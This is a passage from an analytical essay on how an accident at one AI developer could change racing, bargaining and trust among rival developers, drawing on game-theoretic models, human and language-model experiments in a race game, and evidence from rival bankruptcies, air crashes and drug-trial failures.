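Whether A gains by slowing down after B's accident depends on what B and the other developers do next. B may race to catch up, accept that it has lost, or leave the race. It may also gamble by using a system before understanding it well enough to do so safely.

### When the developer that has fallen behind gambles

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) models two states that compete to use a new technology for strategic advantage. Each state has a level of technical knowledge from one to three, which rises by chance over time. In every period it can wait or try to use some version of the technology. The most capable version it knows how to build is the most likely to win the race and to cause a disaster. A version one level lower is safer but less effective. At the third level the technology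 works perfectly and safely, which gives the states a reason to wait. A disaster reduces each state's utility by 1, and losing the race reduces the loser's utility by e, the enmity between them.

Suppose a state's attempt ends the race with probability d, either in victory or in disaster, and causes a disaster with probability δ. An attempt that fails harmlessly leaves the state where it started, so only attempts that end the race matter, and a share δ/d of those end in disaster. The state should therefore try now if δ/d is smaller than its expected loss from waiting. For two level states that would otherwise both wait, that loss is e/2, so they start using the safer version once e × d exceeds 2δ. Stafford and colleagues derive the same threshold.

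A state that has fallen behind expects to lose more by waiting, because it will probably lose the race. But it also runs a higher risk if it keeps racing, because it has to use its best technology just to match a safer version of the leader's.

Suppose A and B are level and enmity is 0.6. Each has a cautious version that ends the race 30% of the time and causes a disaster 1% of the time, and a bold version that ends the race 45% of the time and causes a disaster 11% of the time. B then loses some of its knowledge in an accident, and its best remaining version carries the 11% risk. That version ends the race 30% of the time if the setback is small and 15% of the time if it is large. The table applies the paper's rules to these hypothetical values, assuming that knowledge grows slowly compared with the pace of attempts.

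| B's setback | What B does | What A does | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Uses its cautious version | Uses its cautious version | 3% |
| Small | Gambles on its best version | Uses its bold version | 28% |
| Large | Waits | Uses its cautious version | 3% |

After the small setback, 37% of B's race-ending attempts would be disasters. B would lose about 0.6 by waiting, so it takes the risk. A then does slightly better with its bold version, which may end the race before B wins it or causes a disaster. If A stayed with its cautious version, the chance of disaster would be 20%. After the large setback, 73% of B's race-ending attempts would be disasters, so B waits and A can be careful.

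Stafford and colleagues prove a similar result about whether a gap between competitors is more dangerous than a tie. A gap is more dangerous when the product of enmity and the effectiveness of the less advanced technology is high enough, and less dangerous when that product is somewhat lower. The proof assumes that the cautious version is very safe, that the bold version carries an intermediate risk, and that technical progress is either slow enough or fast enough. They compare the trailing competitor to a runner who is too far behind to win fairly but close enough to win by cutting a corner.

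With an enmity of 0.3, B would wait even after the small setback, because it would lose only about 0.32 by waiting. B also waits, even with an enmity of 0.6, if the accident frightens it enough to raise its own estimate of the risk from 11% to more than about 18%. The most dangerous accident in this example therefore reduces B's capability slightly without frightening it. If the accident leads to a halt, B can't gamble until the halt ends, but it may then be more tempted to if A has moved ahead.

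This differs from "Racing to the precipice", where a second team takes more precautions as it falls further behind. In that model, the laggard cannot win against a leader that responds optimally, whereas in the model by Stafford and colleagues it always has some chance of winning. The latter seems closer to a race in which nobody knows where the finish line is.

### When safer technology leads to bolder use

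Investigating B's accident may make the technology safer, for instance by finding a fault that other developers can fix. Stafford and colleagues show that safer technology can increase the total danger, because developers may use a more powerful system once it becomes less risky. They call this risk compensation.

In one of the paper's examples, one state is a level ahead and enmity is 0.3. If the most capable version has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster, there is an equilibrium in which both states wait, and they use the cautious version only if the laggard draws level. Below about 17%, the only equilibrium is for both to use their most capable versions at every stage. Under the paper's rules and values, the overall chance of disaster works out at about 4% when the risk per attempt is 21%, and about 17% when it is 16%. Reducing the risk per attempt by five percentage points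 therefore makes a disaster about four times as likely overall. Even cutting that risk to 5%, the lowest value in the example, would leave the overall chance at about 5%.

The jump is so large because both states change their behaviour at nearly the same point. If enmity is high enough that they already use their most capable versions, they can't switch to bolder behaviour, so safety improvements reduce the danger. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes delay sharing partial safety results until the work can reduce the risk substantially. But after an accident, other developers might repeat B's mistake during the delay.

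### Developers who copy success

Han and colleagues model a population of developers that race in pairs and tend to copy strategies that earn more. Let s be the speed of unsafe developers relative to safe ones, and p the probability of a setback that can wipe out an unsafe developer's earnings. In a short race, where the final prize matters far more than earnings along the way, the outcome depends on where p falls relative to two thresholds.

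If every developer is unsafe, the race ends s times faster, but each developer keeps its share of the prize only with probability 1 − p. The group therefore does better with safe development when s(1 − p) < 1, that is, when p > 1 − 1/s.

An individual developer's payoff also depends on its opponent. A safe developer gets half the prize against another safe developer and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer gets half the prize against another unsafe developer and all of it against a safe one, adjusted in both cases for speed (s) and the risk of a setback (p). If both kinds of opponent are equally likely, being safe has the higher expected payoff only when 1 > 3s(1 − p), or p > 1 − 1/(3s).

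With s at 1.5, these formulas give the earlier thresholds of 0.33 and 0.78. If B's accident raises the other developers' estimate of p from 0.6 to 0.8, the estimate passes the second threshold, and safe development should spread without regulation. If the estimate rises from 0.4 to only 0.7, developers remain in what Han and colleagues call the dilemma zone, where they would be better off if all were safe but tend to become unsafe. If cutting corners makes development three times as fast, the thresholds rise to 0.67 and 0.89, and it takes a more frightening accident to make safe development spread.

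The length of the race also affects which developers prevail. With a setback probability of 0.6, unsafe developers dominate when the prize is close, but safe and conditionally safe ones prevail when it is far off, because earnings in each round then outweigh the prize. An accident that made advanced AI seem more distant, perhaps because governments responded with strict rules, could therefore encourage caution even if nobody changed their estimate of the setback probability.

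### How people play the race game

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Domingos and Han tested a version of this game on people recruited online. Each participant played a company and chose Safe or Unsafe each round. Before choosing, players could see both sides' last moves, progress, earnings and accumulated risk. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round, so the average length was nine. The player with the most progress won 100 points, while a single round earned a player between 0.6 and 2.4.

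A winner who had always chosen Unsafe had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing everything, depending on the treatment. The risk was proportionally lower for a winner who had chosen Unsafe less often.

Domingos and Han had predicted that people would make fewer Unsafe choices at 90% than at 60%, and that a person's general attitude to risk would predict their choices. The results supported neither prediction. They added the 10% treatment later. Their findings about falling behind come from exploratory analyses, which are weaker evidence because researchers choose them after seeing the data.

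When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 34%, in the version of the analysis where the effect was statistically significant. For a player otherwise equally likely to choose either, this would raise the probability of choosing Unsafe from 50% to 57%. The rival's last choice had a larger and more reliable effect. If it was Unsafe, the odds rose by about 83%, which would take the same player from 50% to 65%. A player would have to be about two steps behind for position to have as large an effect, and falling that far behind takes four rounds of playing Safe against an unsafe rival.

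These results suggest that A and the other developers may respond more to how B behaves after its accident than to how far B has fallen back. They may follow B whether it becomes visibly more careful or gambles. However, the analysis can't establish that one player's choice caused the other's, because both depended on everything that had happened in the race so far.

The game also differs from a real accident in two important ways. Players fell behind only through their own and their rivals' choices, never through a setback. The risk from choosing Unsafe applied only to players who won or tied, so a player who stayed behind lost nothing by choosing it. A real developer that took a risk and failed would be harmed whether or not it won the race, so the game probably overstates how tempting it is to take risks when behind.

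### Language models in the same game

*Humans Are More Diverse* repeats the experiment with language models. In the first five rounds of two-player races, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, and 73% to 83% for the three Gemini models.

People varied more in their play than GPT-5.4-nano, although their averages were similar. A clustering analysis found eleven common patterns of play. People used all eleven, while three accounted for 95% of GPT-5-nano's games. The risk treatment also influenced some models much more than it influenced people. Claude Opus 5, for example, chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high.

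The AI models also differed in how they responded to rivals. In a statistical model that predicted people's choices, the rival's last move accounted for 48% of the total weight. The share was 51% for Claude Sonnet 5 but 4% for GPT-5-nano, for which the gap between the players mattered most. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when it was ahead or tied for first and 33% when it was last. For GPT-5.4-nano, the figures were 84% and 87%.

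Instructions had a larger effect than position. Changing the prompt's description of the company's executive from the least to the most risk-seeking raised the rate of Unsafe choices by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, risk attitudes measured before the game had almost no relation to how they played.

It is also unclear how well models understand the game. In a detailed comprehension test, one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly updated the state of the race only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs only 17% of the time. A model that makes these errors can still produce a plausible series of moves.

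Neither experiment can predict how a particular company or government would react to a competitor's accident. The participants decided alone, for small stakes, about a risk that fell only on themselves. Companies have investors, regulators and reputations to consider, and their staff may disagree or resign. Governments must also consider military threats and public opinion. At most, the human results show that a rival's unsafe conduct, and perhaps a poor position, can accompany less caution in people with no particular taste for risk. That makes it more plausible that a competitor that is behind would gamble, but it doesn't show how often this would happen. The results with language models are relevant mainly if developers use such models to make or advise on decisions. In that case, the choice of model and prompt could matter more than the state of the race.

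### When one of three labs slows down

With more than two developers, B's accident also changes how the others compete with each other. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models three labs during a "takeoff period", which starts when AI automates machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use to make its models more capable. When the labs race, each chooses 50%, the period lasts 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, the share is 0.06%, the period lasts 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 6%.

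The difference comes from how much risk reduction each lab requires before it accepts a month's delay. Under a shared rule, a month's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the cumulative hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points, the monthly discount rate. A racing lab requires a reduction of 8.3 points. Each lab counts only a third of the danger it creates, which adds 0.5 points to the requirement, and a month's delay reduces its chance of winning a commercial prize, which adds another 7.5.

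The next table shows what happens if one lab restrains itself and the other two respond. An accident that made B stop nearly all of its research would lead to much the same results as those in the last row.

| Restrained lab's research share | Share chosen by each of the other two | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if all three labs adopted the restrained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 75% | 75% |
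| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

The other two labs slow down slightly. When one lab almost stops, each of the others has nearly a one-half chance of winning the prize, up from a third, so each has more to lose from a catastrophe and less to gain from additional speed. By the model's formulas, each will now accept a month's delay if it reduces the hazard by at least about 7.5 points, down from 8.3.

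The other labs' response depends on the size of the prize. With three labs, a small restraint by one makes the others slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab's business is worth without it. If the prize is smaller, they speed up. In the main example, the prize is worth exactly three times as much, so the first small restraint has no effect on the others. With four labs, the prize would have to be worth more than eight times what each business is worth without it for the others to slow down.

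The same formulas can represent an accident that delays B by a year without stopping it. B's chance of the prize falls from 33% to 17%, and the amount it gains from additional speed falls by 16%, compared with 3% for the other two labs. Other things being equal, B therefore slows down the most. This is the opposite of the gamble in the model by Stafford and colleagues, mainly because that model includes enmity between competitors. Here, a lab that misses the prize doesn't mind who wins instead, and it keeps its existing business, which a catastrophe would destroy. B's response may therefore depend on whether losing the race would threaten its survival or only disappoint it.

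These numbers describe a scenario and are not forecasts. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead, a common rule reduces it to 3.8%. Each lab chooses its research share only once, so the model cannot show how labs would change course after an accident.

### The loss of one competitor

If B leaves altogether, the effect in this model depends on what happens to the danger that B contributed. If the industry's total danger at a given research share is the same with two labs as with three, each remaining lab is responsible for half of it instead of a third, and so has more reason to be careful. They reduce their research share to 11%, the period lasts 28 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 53%.

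Suppose instead that each lab adds a fixed amount of danger, so B's share disappears when B leaves. The remaining labs then reduce their research share only to about 35%. By the paper's formulas, the period lasts about 20 months and the chance of catastrophe is about 56%. The overall risk is similar, but it falls mainly because there is one fewer lab, since the remaining labs hardly slow down. Under either assumption, losing a competitor achieves at most about a third of the risk reduction that a common rule would.

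In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, they put more of it into speed and less into safety. So if B closed and its researchers and computers went to the remaining firms, total speed and the risk from AGI should both fall. The remaining firms would have more resources, but they would also face less competition and could put more into safety.

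A competitor's exit isn't necessarily beneficial. If B's resources left the industry instead of moving to its competitors, the pool would no longer be fixed. If the remaining firms attracted new investment as well as B's staff, they would reach AGI sooner, because more resources per firm always speed up development in this model. Those resources could raise or lower risk, depending on the size of the market. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues identify a critical market size above which firms race even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off on average. The effect of additional resources on risk reverses at that size, so the loss of one competitor could matter a great deal in an industry close to it.

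*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), an earlier paper by one of the same researchers, analyses players who compete through an unsafe activity that threatens all of them if it passes an unknown threshold. Two competitors are enough to create danger, but additional competitors make the players less reckless. So if an accident removed one of four developers, the remaining three could become more reckless, while removing one of two would end the competition. It also matters which developer leaves. The most reckless player alone determines which levels of activity can be equilibria, and that player would remain if the accident removed a more cautious one.

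An accident might also leave B in the race but behind two tied leaders. In a three-player version of their model, Stafford and colleagues find that this can be the safest arrangement when enmity and the effectiveness of the laggard's technology are both intermediate. When both are high, a three-way tie is safer, so the same accident would increase the danger. To judge its position, A therefore needs to know where B's resources have gone and whether B is desperate enough to use what it has left, as well as how many competitors remain.

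## Agreeing to slow after an accident: the gap, visibility and trust

No outside authority can force rival states to keep an agreement to slow down, so it will hold only if each side expects to gain more by keeping it than by breaking it. B's accident can change those expectations by affecting the size of the gap, what each side knows about the gap, and how much A trusts B to keep its word.

### A bargain that holds only at some gaps

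*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022, preliminary draft) models two states that could avoid a race by sharing technology. In each period, a state can pay for research, which may produce a discovery. Any discovery that advances the frontier may be transformative AI, which ends the race. Research can also cause a failure that harms both states. The states split the benefits of discoveries both have made, while the leader keeps all the benefits of discoveries only it has made.

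Under the bargain, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap stays the same. If either state breaks the bargain, both race from then on. The laggard gains knowledge but gives up its chance of winning. The leader is sure to win but loses half the benefit of everything it shares. Both suffer fewer failures because only one of them does research.

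In one of the paper's examples, the payoffs per period are 0.9 for each discovery, 1 for winning and −4 for losing. The bargain then holds only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. The laggard would rather race if the gap is one, and the leader would rather race if it is three or more, because the laggard is then not much of a threat. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect.

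The table adds two columns that are not in the paper, calculated by solving the model. The last one shows how costly failures must be for the bargain to hold, measured as the expected cost to each state, per period, of either state's research. In the example this cost is 0.25.

| Gap in discoveries | Laggard's chance of winning a race | Who would break the bargain | Lowest failure cost at which it holds |
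|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | Laggard | 0.64 |
| 2 | 24% | Neither | 0.17 |
| 3 | 17% | Leader | 0.30 |
| 4 | 12% | Leader | 0.36 |

An accident that sets B back one discovery therefore makes the bargain possible if the gap was one, and ends it if the gap was two. The states in this model don't learn from failures, so any added fear has to be assumed, as a higher failure cost. If the accident raises both states' estimate of that cost from 0.25 to 0.30, the bargain survives at a gap of three. If the estimate rises above 0.45, the leader keeps the bargain however far behind B falls, because B's research would endanger the leader too.

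The leader could also replace what B lost. If the gap is three, giving B one discovery restores it to two, and with the model's numbers the leader gains from doing so. It would not give B two discoveries to repair a larger setback.

These results depend on the stakes. If losing the race means a loss of only 1 per period, the bargain fails at every gap, because the leader is no longer worried enough about losing to share. If discoveries are worth little before transformative AI arrives, a laggard that is far enough behind stops racing even without a bargain, and a larger setback can only help.

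A leader might prefer to pay the laggard, B, in money rather than share technology. But the gap then grows as the leader advances, until the leader has no reason to keep paying. A laggard that foresees this may refuse the deal. A setback to B widens the gap, so the leader would stop paying sooner. Deals based on payment are therefore probably more fragile after an accident than deals based on shared technology.

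Stafford and Trager compare their bargain with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The United States and the Soviet Union first negotiated only a ban on spreading nuclear weapons. States without such weapons objected, and the superpowers added guarantees of access to civilian nuclear technology. Several of those states could have built a bomb within about a decade, which gave the superpowers a reason to make a concession. The evidence that such sharing works is mixed. Some studies that Stafford and Trager cite find that states receiving civilian help were more likely to seek weapons, although one of them also finds that joining the treaty made a state less likely to start a weapons programme.

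### What the accident reveals about the gap

The states in that model always know the gap. In reality, A may learn it from an accident and its investigation. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) studies what happens when states learn about each other's capabilities. It starts from the rules of "Racing to the precipice", including the three states of knowledge, but the team with the higher score no longer always wins. If the scores differ by d, that team wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−md)), where m measures how decisive the race is. With a difference of 0.1, the stronger team wins 62% of the time if m is 5, 73% if m is 10, and 99% if m is 50.

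Learning the gap can make the race safer if the states are far apart, because they compete less, or more dangerous if they are close, because they cut safety to get ahead. The next table shows the chance of disaster at four publicly known gaps, with an enmity of 0.5. The middle column uses the 2013 formula, and the last column comes from solving the newer model.

| Publicly known gap | Higher score always wins | m = 10 |
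|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 80% | 58% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 51% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 41% |

Suppose both states think the gap is 0.3, and an investigation then shows that it is 0.1. The chance of disaster doubles if the higher score always wins, but rises only from 41% to 58% if m is 10, which leaves some room for luck. When luck matters, cutting safety improves a state's chance of winning only slightly, so rivals keep some precautions even when they are level.

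This is why Emery-Xu and colleagues depart from the 2013 model on public information. Armstrong and colleagues found that publishing capabilities can make a race more dangerous than if each team knows only its own, but their model is the limiting case of an infinitely decisive race. In an example with an enmity of 0.9 and capabilities spread between 0 and 1.44, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is more dangerous only when decisiveness, m, is above about 6, and is safer below that. Under public information, the danger comes mostly from rivals with similar capabilities, and their caution increases fastest as luck plays a larger part.

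They suggest that races are less decisive early on, when nobody knows which research will succeed. If so, publishing what an accident reveals about capabilities is safer when the goal is distant than when two developers are close to it. One of their historical examples is Sputnik. Its launch in October 1957 showed that the Soviet Union was further along than the United States had thought, and the Americans hurried their own satellite into orbit within four months. A few chosen cases can't test the model, but this one shows how news of a rival's position can speed up a race.

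Stafford and Trager point out that when states interact repeatedly, each can punish the other for breaking an agreement, but only if it can find out about the violation. A model in which each state chooses only once leaves out this additional use of information.

### How quickly each side notices cheating

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh calculate how long firms can hide their progress before an agreement to pace fails. In this version of their model, a new system stays internal for a fixed time L before it becomes visible to the rival, earns profits and creates danger. The two firms start level and pace along the safety threshold. If either sees that the other has sped up, it races from then on.

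With the constants from the earlier examples (α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5) and a constant hazard of 0.9, the growth of a firm's profits, less the hazard, is 0.5 when both firms pace and 0.1 when both race. A firm can raise its rate to 0.6 by cheating, which means racing while its rival still paces. If the rival takes a time L to respond, the cheating firm gets 0.6 until then and builds a lead of (1 − g)L, but gets only 0.1 afterwards. Cheating is worthwhile only if L is long enough for the early gain to outweigh the later loss.

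Let a = r − α + gβ + λ and b = r − α + β + λ, where λ is the hazard. For a constant hazard, the paper's formula for the value of cheating simplifies to

1/a − (1/a − 1/b) × exp(−aL).

The critical lag is the L at which this equals the value of joint pacing, 1/(r − g(α − β)), or 0.4 in the example. The table gives the results, which are not in the paper.

| Hazard the firms believe in | Critical lag | In years, if a unit is ten years |
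|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 3.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 6.1 |
| 0.95 | 0.87 | 8.7 |
| 1 or more | No limit | No limit |

An agreement can therefore survive more secrecy when the firms are more afraid. Suppose each firm can hide its progress for a year. If both believe the hazard is 0.55, an agreement to pace would fail, because the critical lag is only five months. If an accident raises both estimates to 0.65, the critical lag grows to almost seventeen months and the agreement can hold. At a hazard of 1 or more, a firm wouldn't cheat even if its rival never noticed.

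The accident makes an agreement to slow possible only if it frightens both firms. Even then, they may still race, because both firms racing remains an equilibrium at every lag. This version assumes the firms start level, so after a setback to B the result applies only once B has caught up.

Some agreements survive without any monitoring. In one version of Stafford and Trager's model, the laggard can do research in secret while still receiving the leader's discoveries. For some parameter values it chooses not to, because research costs money and may cause failures, and the prize is too far away. In another version, the leader can hide its discoveries, so it shares one at fixed intervals. This agreement can also hold, but it may end if the leader has bad luck and runs out of discoveries to share, because the laggard can't tell this from cheating.

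### When a firm doubts that its rival will ever stop

Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* drops the earlier assumption that each side knows the other would keep an agreement that serves its interests. Each firm thinks its rival may be a type that never stops, whatever the danger. A firm's trust is the probability it assigns to its rival being rational. Stopping is still permanent, but news that a firm has stopped now reaches its rival after a random delay.

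Rational firms can stop in two ways. They can both stop on an agreed date, or one can stop first and hope the other follows when it finds out. Stopping on an agreed date usually requires less trust, but it tempts each firm to keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped.

In the paper's example, r is 0.1, the hazard is 1, α is 0.5 and β is 0.25. If a unit is a year, racing carries a 63% chance of disaster in the first year. Suppose the news takes two years to arrive on average. The model then has three zones of trust:

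| Trust in the rival | What can happen |
|---|---|
| Below 9% | Both firms race until disaster |
| 9% to 17% | Rational firms may stop together at once, or both may race until disaster |
| Above 17% | Stopping together remains possible, and endless racing between rational firms becomes less likely as trust rises |

In the highest zone, the chance that two rational firms never stop is at most the square of the threshold odds divided by the actual odds. At a trust of 30%, that chance is at most 24%. The thresholds are low because racing forever is worth 1.2 years of current profit and a joint stop is worth ten years, so even a small chance that the rival will stop justifies the gamble.

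Faster news can make matters worse before it makes them better. At a trust level of 8.3%, rational firms can stop together if the average delay is more than about 2.3 years, because a firm that waited for proof would have to race for too long. If the delay is between about seven months and 2.3 years, the wait is short enough to be tempting, so each firm waits for the other and both race until disaster. Below about seven months, a firm gains by stopping first because a rational rival will quickly follow. Even with instant news, the probability that two rational firms at this level of trust race forever can be as high as 30%.

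When trust is complete, faster news only helps. Endless racing stops being an equilibrium once the average delay is shorter than (λ − α + β)/(rα). This threshold is 15 years in the example and would be 11 years at a hazard of 0.8. As with the deployment lag, a higher hazard makes slow detection less of an obstacle.

### What an accident does to trust and disclosure

B's accident can both raise A's estimate of the danger and lower its trust in B. Suppose A and B trust each other at 20%, news takes two years on average, and both put the hazard at 0.8. *Racing to Ruin* gives formulas that put the middle zone between 17% and 24%, so they may or may not stop. If the accident raises the perceived hazard to 1 but trust stays at 20%, the zone falls to between 9% and 17%, and their trust is high enough for either to stop first. If the accident also cuts A's trust in B to 8%, A will not stop, despite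 the higher perceived hazard. The model gives both firms the same level of trust, but an agreed stop requires both to follow through, so one firm's doubts are enough to prevent it.

An accident should lower A's trust in B only if it is evidence about B's willingness to stop. An honest engineering mistake is weak evidence of that. Ignored warnings, a cover-up or B's behaviour afterward would be stronger evidence. Suppose 80% of rational developers would voluntarily halt after such an accident, but only 20% of those that never intend to stop for good would do so. If A's trust was 8%, a voluntary halt by B should raise it to 26%. If A's trust was 20% and B carries on, it should fall to 6%. A halt that a regulator imposes, or that the damage makes unavoidable, is no evidence either way.

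An accident can also prove that a developer has been cheating. In Stafford and Trager's version with secret research, if the laggard causes a failure, the leader learns that the laggard has broken its promise, and the bargain ends. The laggard would want to conceal the failure, but in the model it can't.

None of these models lets a developer choose whether to disclose an accident, but their payoffs suggest when it would want to. In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, with m at 10 and an enmity of 0.5, suppose A believes it leads by 0.2, but an accident at B that A hasn't heard about has widened the lead to 0.3. B's payoff is 0.35 if it reveals the setback and 0.29 if it doesn't, because A takes more precautions when it knows its lead is larger. Now suppose A believes it leads by 0.3 but the true lead is 0.1. B's payoff is 0.29 if A finds out and 0.43 if A doesn't, because A then keeps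 taking precautions that make it easier to beat.

B therefore gains by showing that it has fallen back and by hiding that it is close. If A understands this, it should treat B's silence after an accident as a sign that B is closer than it looks. B also needs a way to prove what it discloses, since it would like A to believe it is far behind even when it isn't. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a related failure in the 1950s, when Soviet leaders boasted about their long-range missiles, hoping to discourage the United States. They offered no proof, and the Americans, believing they were behind, built faster. By 1961 the United States had 40 of these missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

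### What embedded evaluators would change

An embedded evaluator is an outside organisation that works inside a developer and can see its unreleased systems. Fudenberg and Koh, who give METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) as an example, argue that such an evaluator would shorten or remove the lag before a rival learns of internal progress. With the earlier constants and a one-year lag, pacing can last only if both firms believe the hazard is at least 0.61. Without a lag, 0.50 is enough. An accident that raised both firms' estimate of the hazard from 0.45 to 0.55 would therefore make an agreement possible if evaluators had removed the lag, but not if the lag were still one year.

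Each firm needs an evaluator. An evaluator at A lets B see quickly whether A is cheating, which makes A's promise believable, but it doesn't stop B from racing in secret for a year. Offering to accept an evaluator if B does the same would fit the model better than A accepting one alone, although going first might raise B's trust in A.

*Racing to Ruin* gives a reason to be cautious about evaluators that are only moderately fast. At a trust of 8.3%, cutting the average delay from three years to one would leave the firms unable to stop together, because with a one-year delay they would need a trust of more than 11%. An evaluator would therefore have to report within months, or give each firm better reasons to believe that the other is willing to stop. It might do the latter by examining the firms' plans and how they make decisions, but the model treats trust as fixed, so it can't show how much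 this would help.

If the race is close and decisive, publishing exact capabilities could lead both developers to cut safety. An evaluator might avoid this by confirming only that a developer is keeping to the agreed pace. After an accident at B, though, the evaluator could do more good by confirming how much capability B has lost, because A would have little reason to take B's word for it.

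## How competitors reacted to a rival's failure in other industries

Race models disagree about whether a leader slows down after a rival's accident, but economists have measured how firms in other industries responded when a competitor failed. They distinguish contagion, where the failure is bad news for the whole industry, for example because it exposes a weakness that other firms share, from the competition effect, which helps surviving firms because they can take the failed firm's customers. In a race model, contagion roughly corresponds to a rise in shared risk, and the competition effect to a wider lead. Most failures probably produce both effects, so the average response shows only their net effect.

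### Bankruptcies and share prices

Much of the evidence comes from event studies, which measure how news changes a company's share price. The researcher estimates how the share normally moves with the stock market and subtracts that expected movement from the share's actual movement when the news came out. Economists call the remainder the abnormal return. Suppose a share usually moves 1.2 times as much as the market. If the market falls by 0.5%, the share would be expected to fall by 0.6%, so if it falls by 1.6%, its abnormal return is −1.0%.

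*Contagion and Competitive Intraindustry Effects of Bankruptcy Announcements* (Lang and Stulz, 1992) applied this method to the competitors of bankrupt firms, using American share prices from 1970 to 1989. When a firm announced its bankruptcy, a portfolio of its competitors, weighted by size, lost 1% on average. Contagion therefore slightly outweighed the competition effect on average. The bankrupt firms lost 21.7%, according to *Effects of advertising and R&D on spillovers from a rival’s bankruptcy* (2023).

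To separate the two effects, Lang and Stulz compared industries where each should be strong. Competitors lost more if their shares usually moved with those of the bankrupt firm, which suggests the firms depended on the same conditions. Competitors also lost more in industries with high debt. Part of that difference is arithmetic. If a company is worth 100 and owes 80, its shares are worth 20, so a fall of 1 in the company's value lowers its share price by 5%.

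The competition effect should be strongest in concentrated industries, where a few firms have most of the sales. If one of ten equal firms fails and the others divide its customers equally, each survivor's sales rise by 11%, whereas if one of two fails, the survivor's sales double. *Industry contagion in loan spreads* cites Lang and Stulz's evidence that competitors can benefit from a bankruptcy in a concentrated industry, and it finds a similar pattern in bank lending. Companies paid higher interest on loans they took out within two years of a rival's bankruptcy, but the increase was smaller in concentrated industries.

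Other studies mostly agree that the industry matters. Cheng and McDonald, in *Industry structure and ripple effects of bankruptcy announcements*, found that surviving airlines gained value after a competitor's bankruptcy while surviving railroads lost it, a difference they attribute to market structure. *The intra-industry effects of chapter 11 filings* tests why contagion occurs and finds that analysts lower their forecasts of rivals' earnings after a bankruptcy. However, da Silva (2020), in the master's dissertation *Contagion intra-industry effects of bankruptcies*, found that share prices fell in industries with little competition, where Lang and Stulz's theory would predict the smallest losses or even gains.

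Investors may also overreact. *Inter-Industry contagion and the competitive effects of financial distress announcements* (2002) distinguishes informational contagion, which reflects what the news implies about other firms, from pure contagion, which has no such basis. An AI developer's investors or staff could panic in the same way after a rival's accident, and any slowdown this caused might end once the panic passed.

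Share prices are a poor guide to how fast a leader will go. A competitor's shares might rise because investors expect it to expand into the market its rival has lost, or because they expect it to earn the same profits with less effort. Both would appear as a competition effect, but only expansion would mean a faster race.

### Rival airlines after a crash

An air crash is closer to an AI accident than a bankruptcy is, because it raises questions about safety and the airline usually survives. According to a student thesis by Havelaar, Chance and Ferris (1987) studied 49 crashes and found that shares in the airline involved fell by an average of 1.2% on the day, but found no effect on the industry as a whole. Some airlines could still have gained while others lost, leaving the average near zero.

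Bosch, Eckard and Singal (1998), in *The Competitive Impact of Air Crashes*, looked for those gains and losses in American data from 1978 to 1996. After a crash, passengers might switch to other airlines, or they might fly less. Only airlines that compete directly with the crashed carrier should gain much from switching, whereas a general fear of flying should harm them all. Bosch and colleagues therefore measured how far each airline's market overlapped with that of the crashed carrier, and fitted an equation of this form:

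abnormal return = constant + slope × overlap

The constant measures the effect on an airline with no overlap, and the slope measures the gain from switching. With a hypothetical constant of −1% and slope of 4%, an airline with no overlap would lose 1%, one with an overlap of 0.25 would break even, and one with an overlap of 0.5 would gain 1%. The evidence supported both effects: direct competitors benefited from switching, but the crash also hurt airlines in general.

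By analogy, an accident at an AI developer might benefit its closest competitor and harm developers in other parts of the market. A leading developer whose customers differ from the rival's would suffer from the public's alarm and gain little business. But the study covers only share prices, so it can't show whether other airlines became more careful about safety.

### Drug developers after a competitor's trial failed

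Krieger (2021) notes in *Trials and Terminations* that event studies measure how outsiders value competitors, and he instead studies what the competitors did. His data cover 10,639 drug projects between 1997 and 2014, each consisting of one drug for one disease. All were in phase II trials, usually the first major test of whether a drug works in patients. Only about 16% of drugs that enter phase II eventually win approval, so firms had good reason to watch each other's results.

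A competing project aimed to treat the same disease as the firm's own project (a shared market) or acted on the same biological target in the same way (a shared technology). Krieger compared how often firms ended projects in the two quarters after a competitor's failure with how often they ended projects of the same age, for the same disease, without such news. Firms ended 1.2% of projects in an average quarter. The last column of the table applies the estimated changes to that rate.

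| What the failed project shared with the firm's own | Change in the rate at which firms ended their projects | Projects ended per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Technology and market | +109% | 2.5% |
| Technology only | +17% | 1.4% |
| Market only | No significant change | 1.2% |

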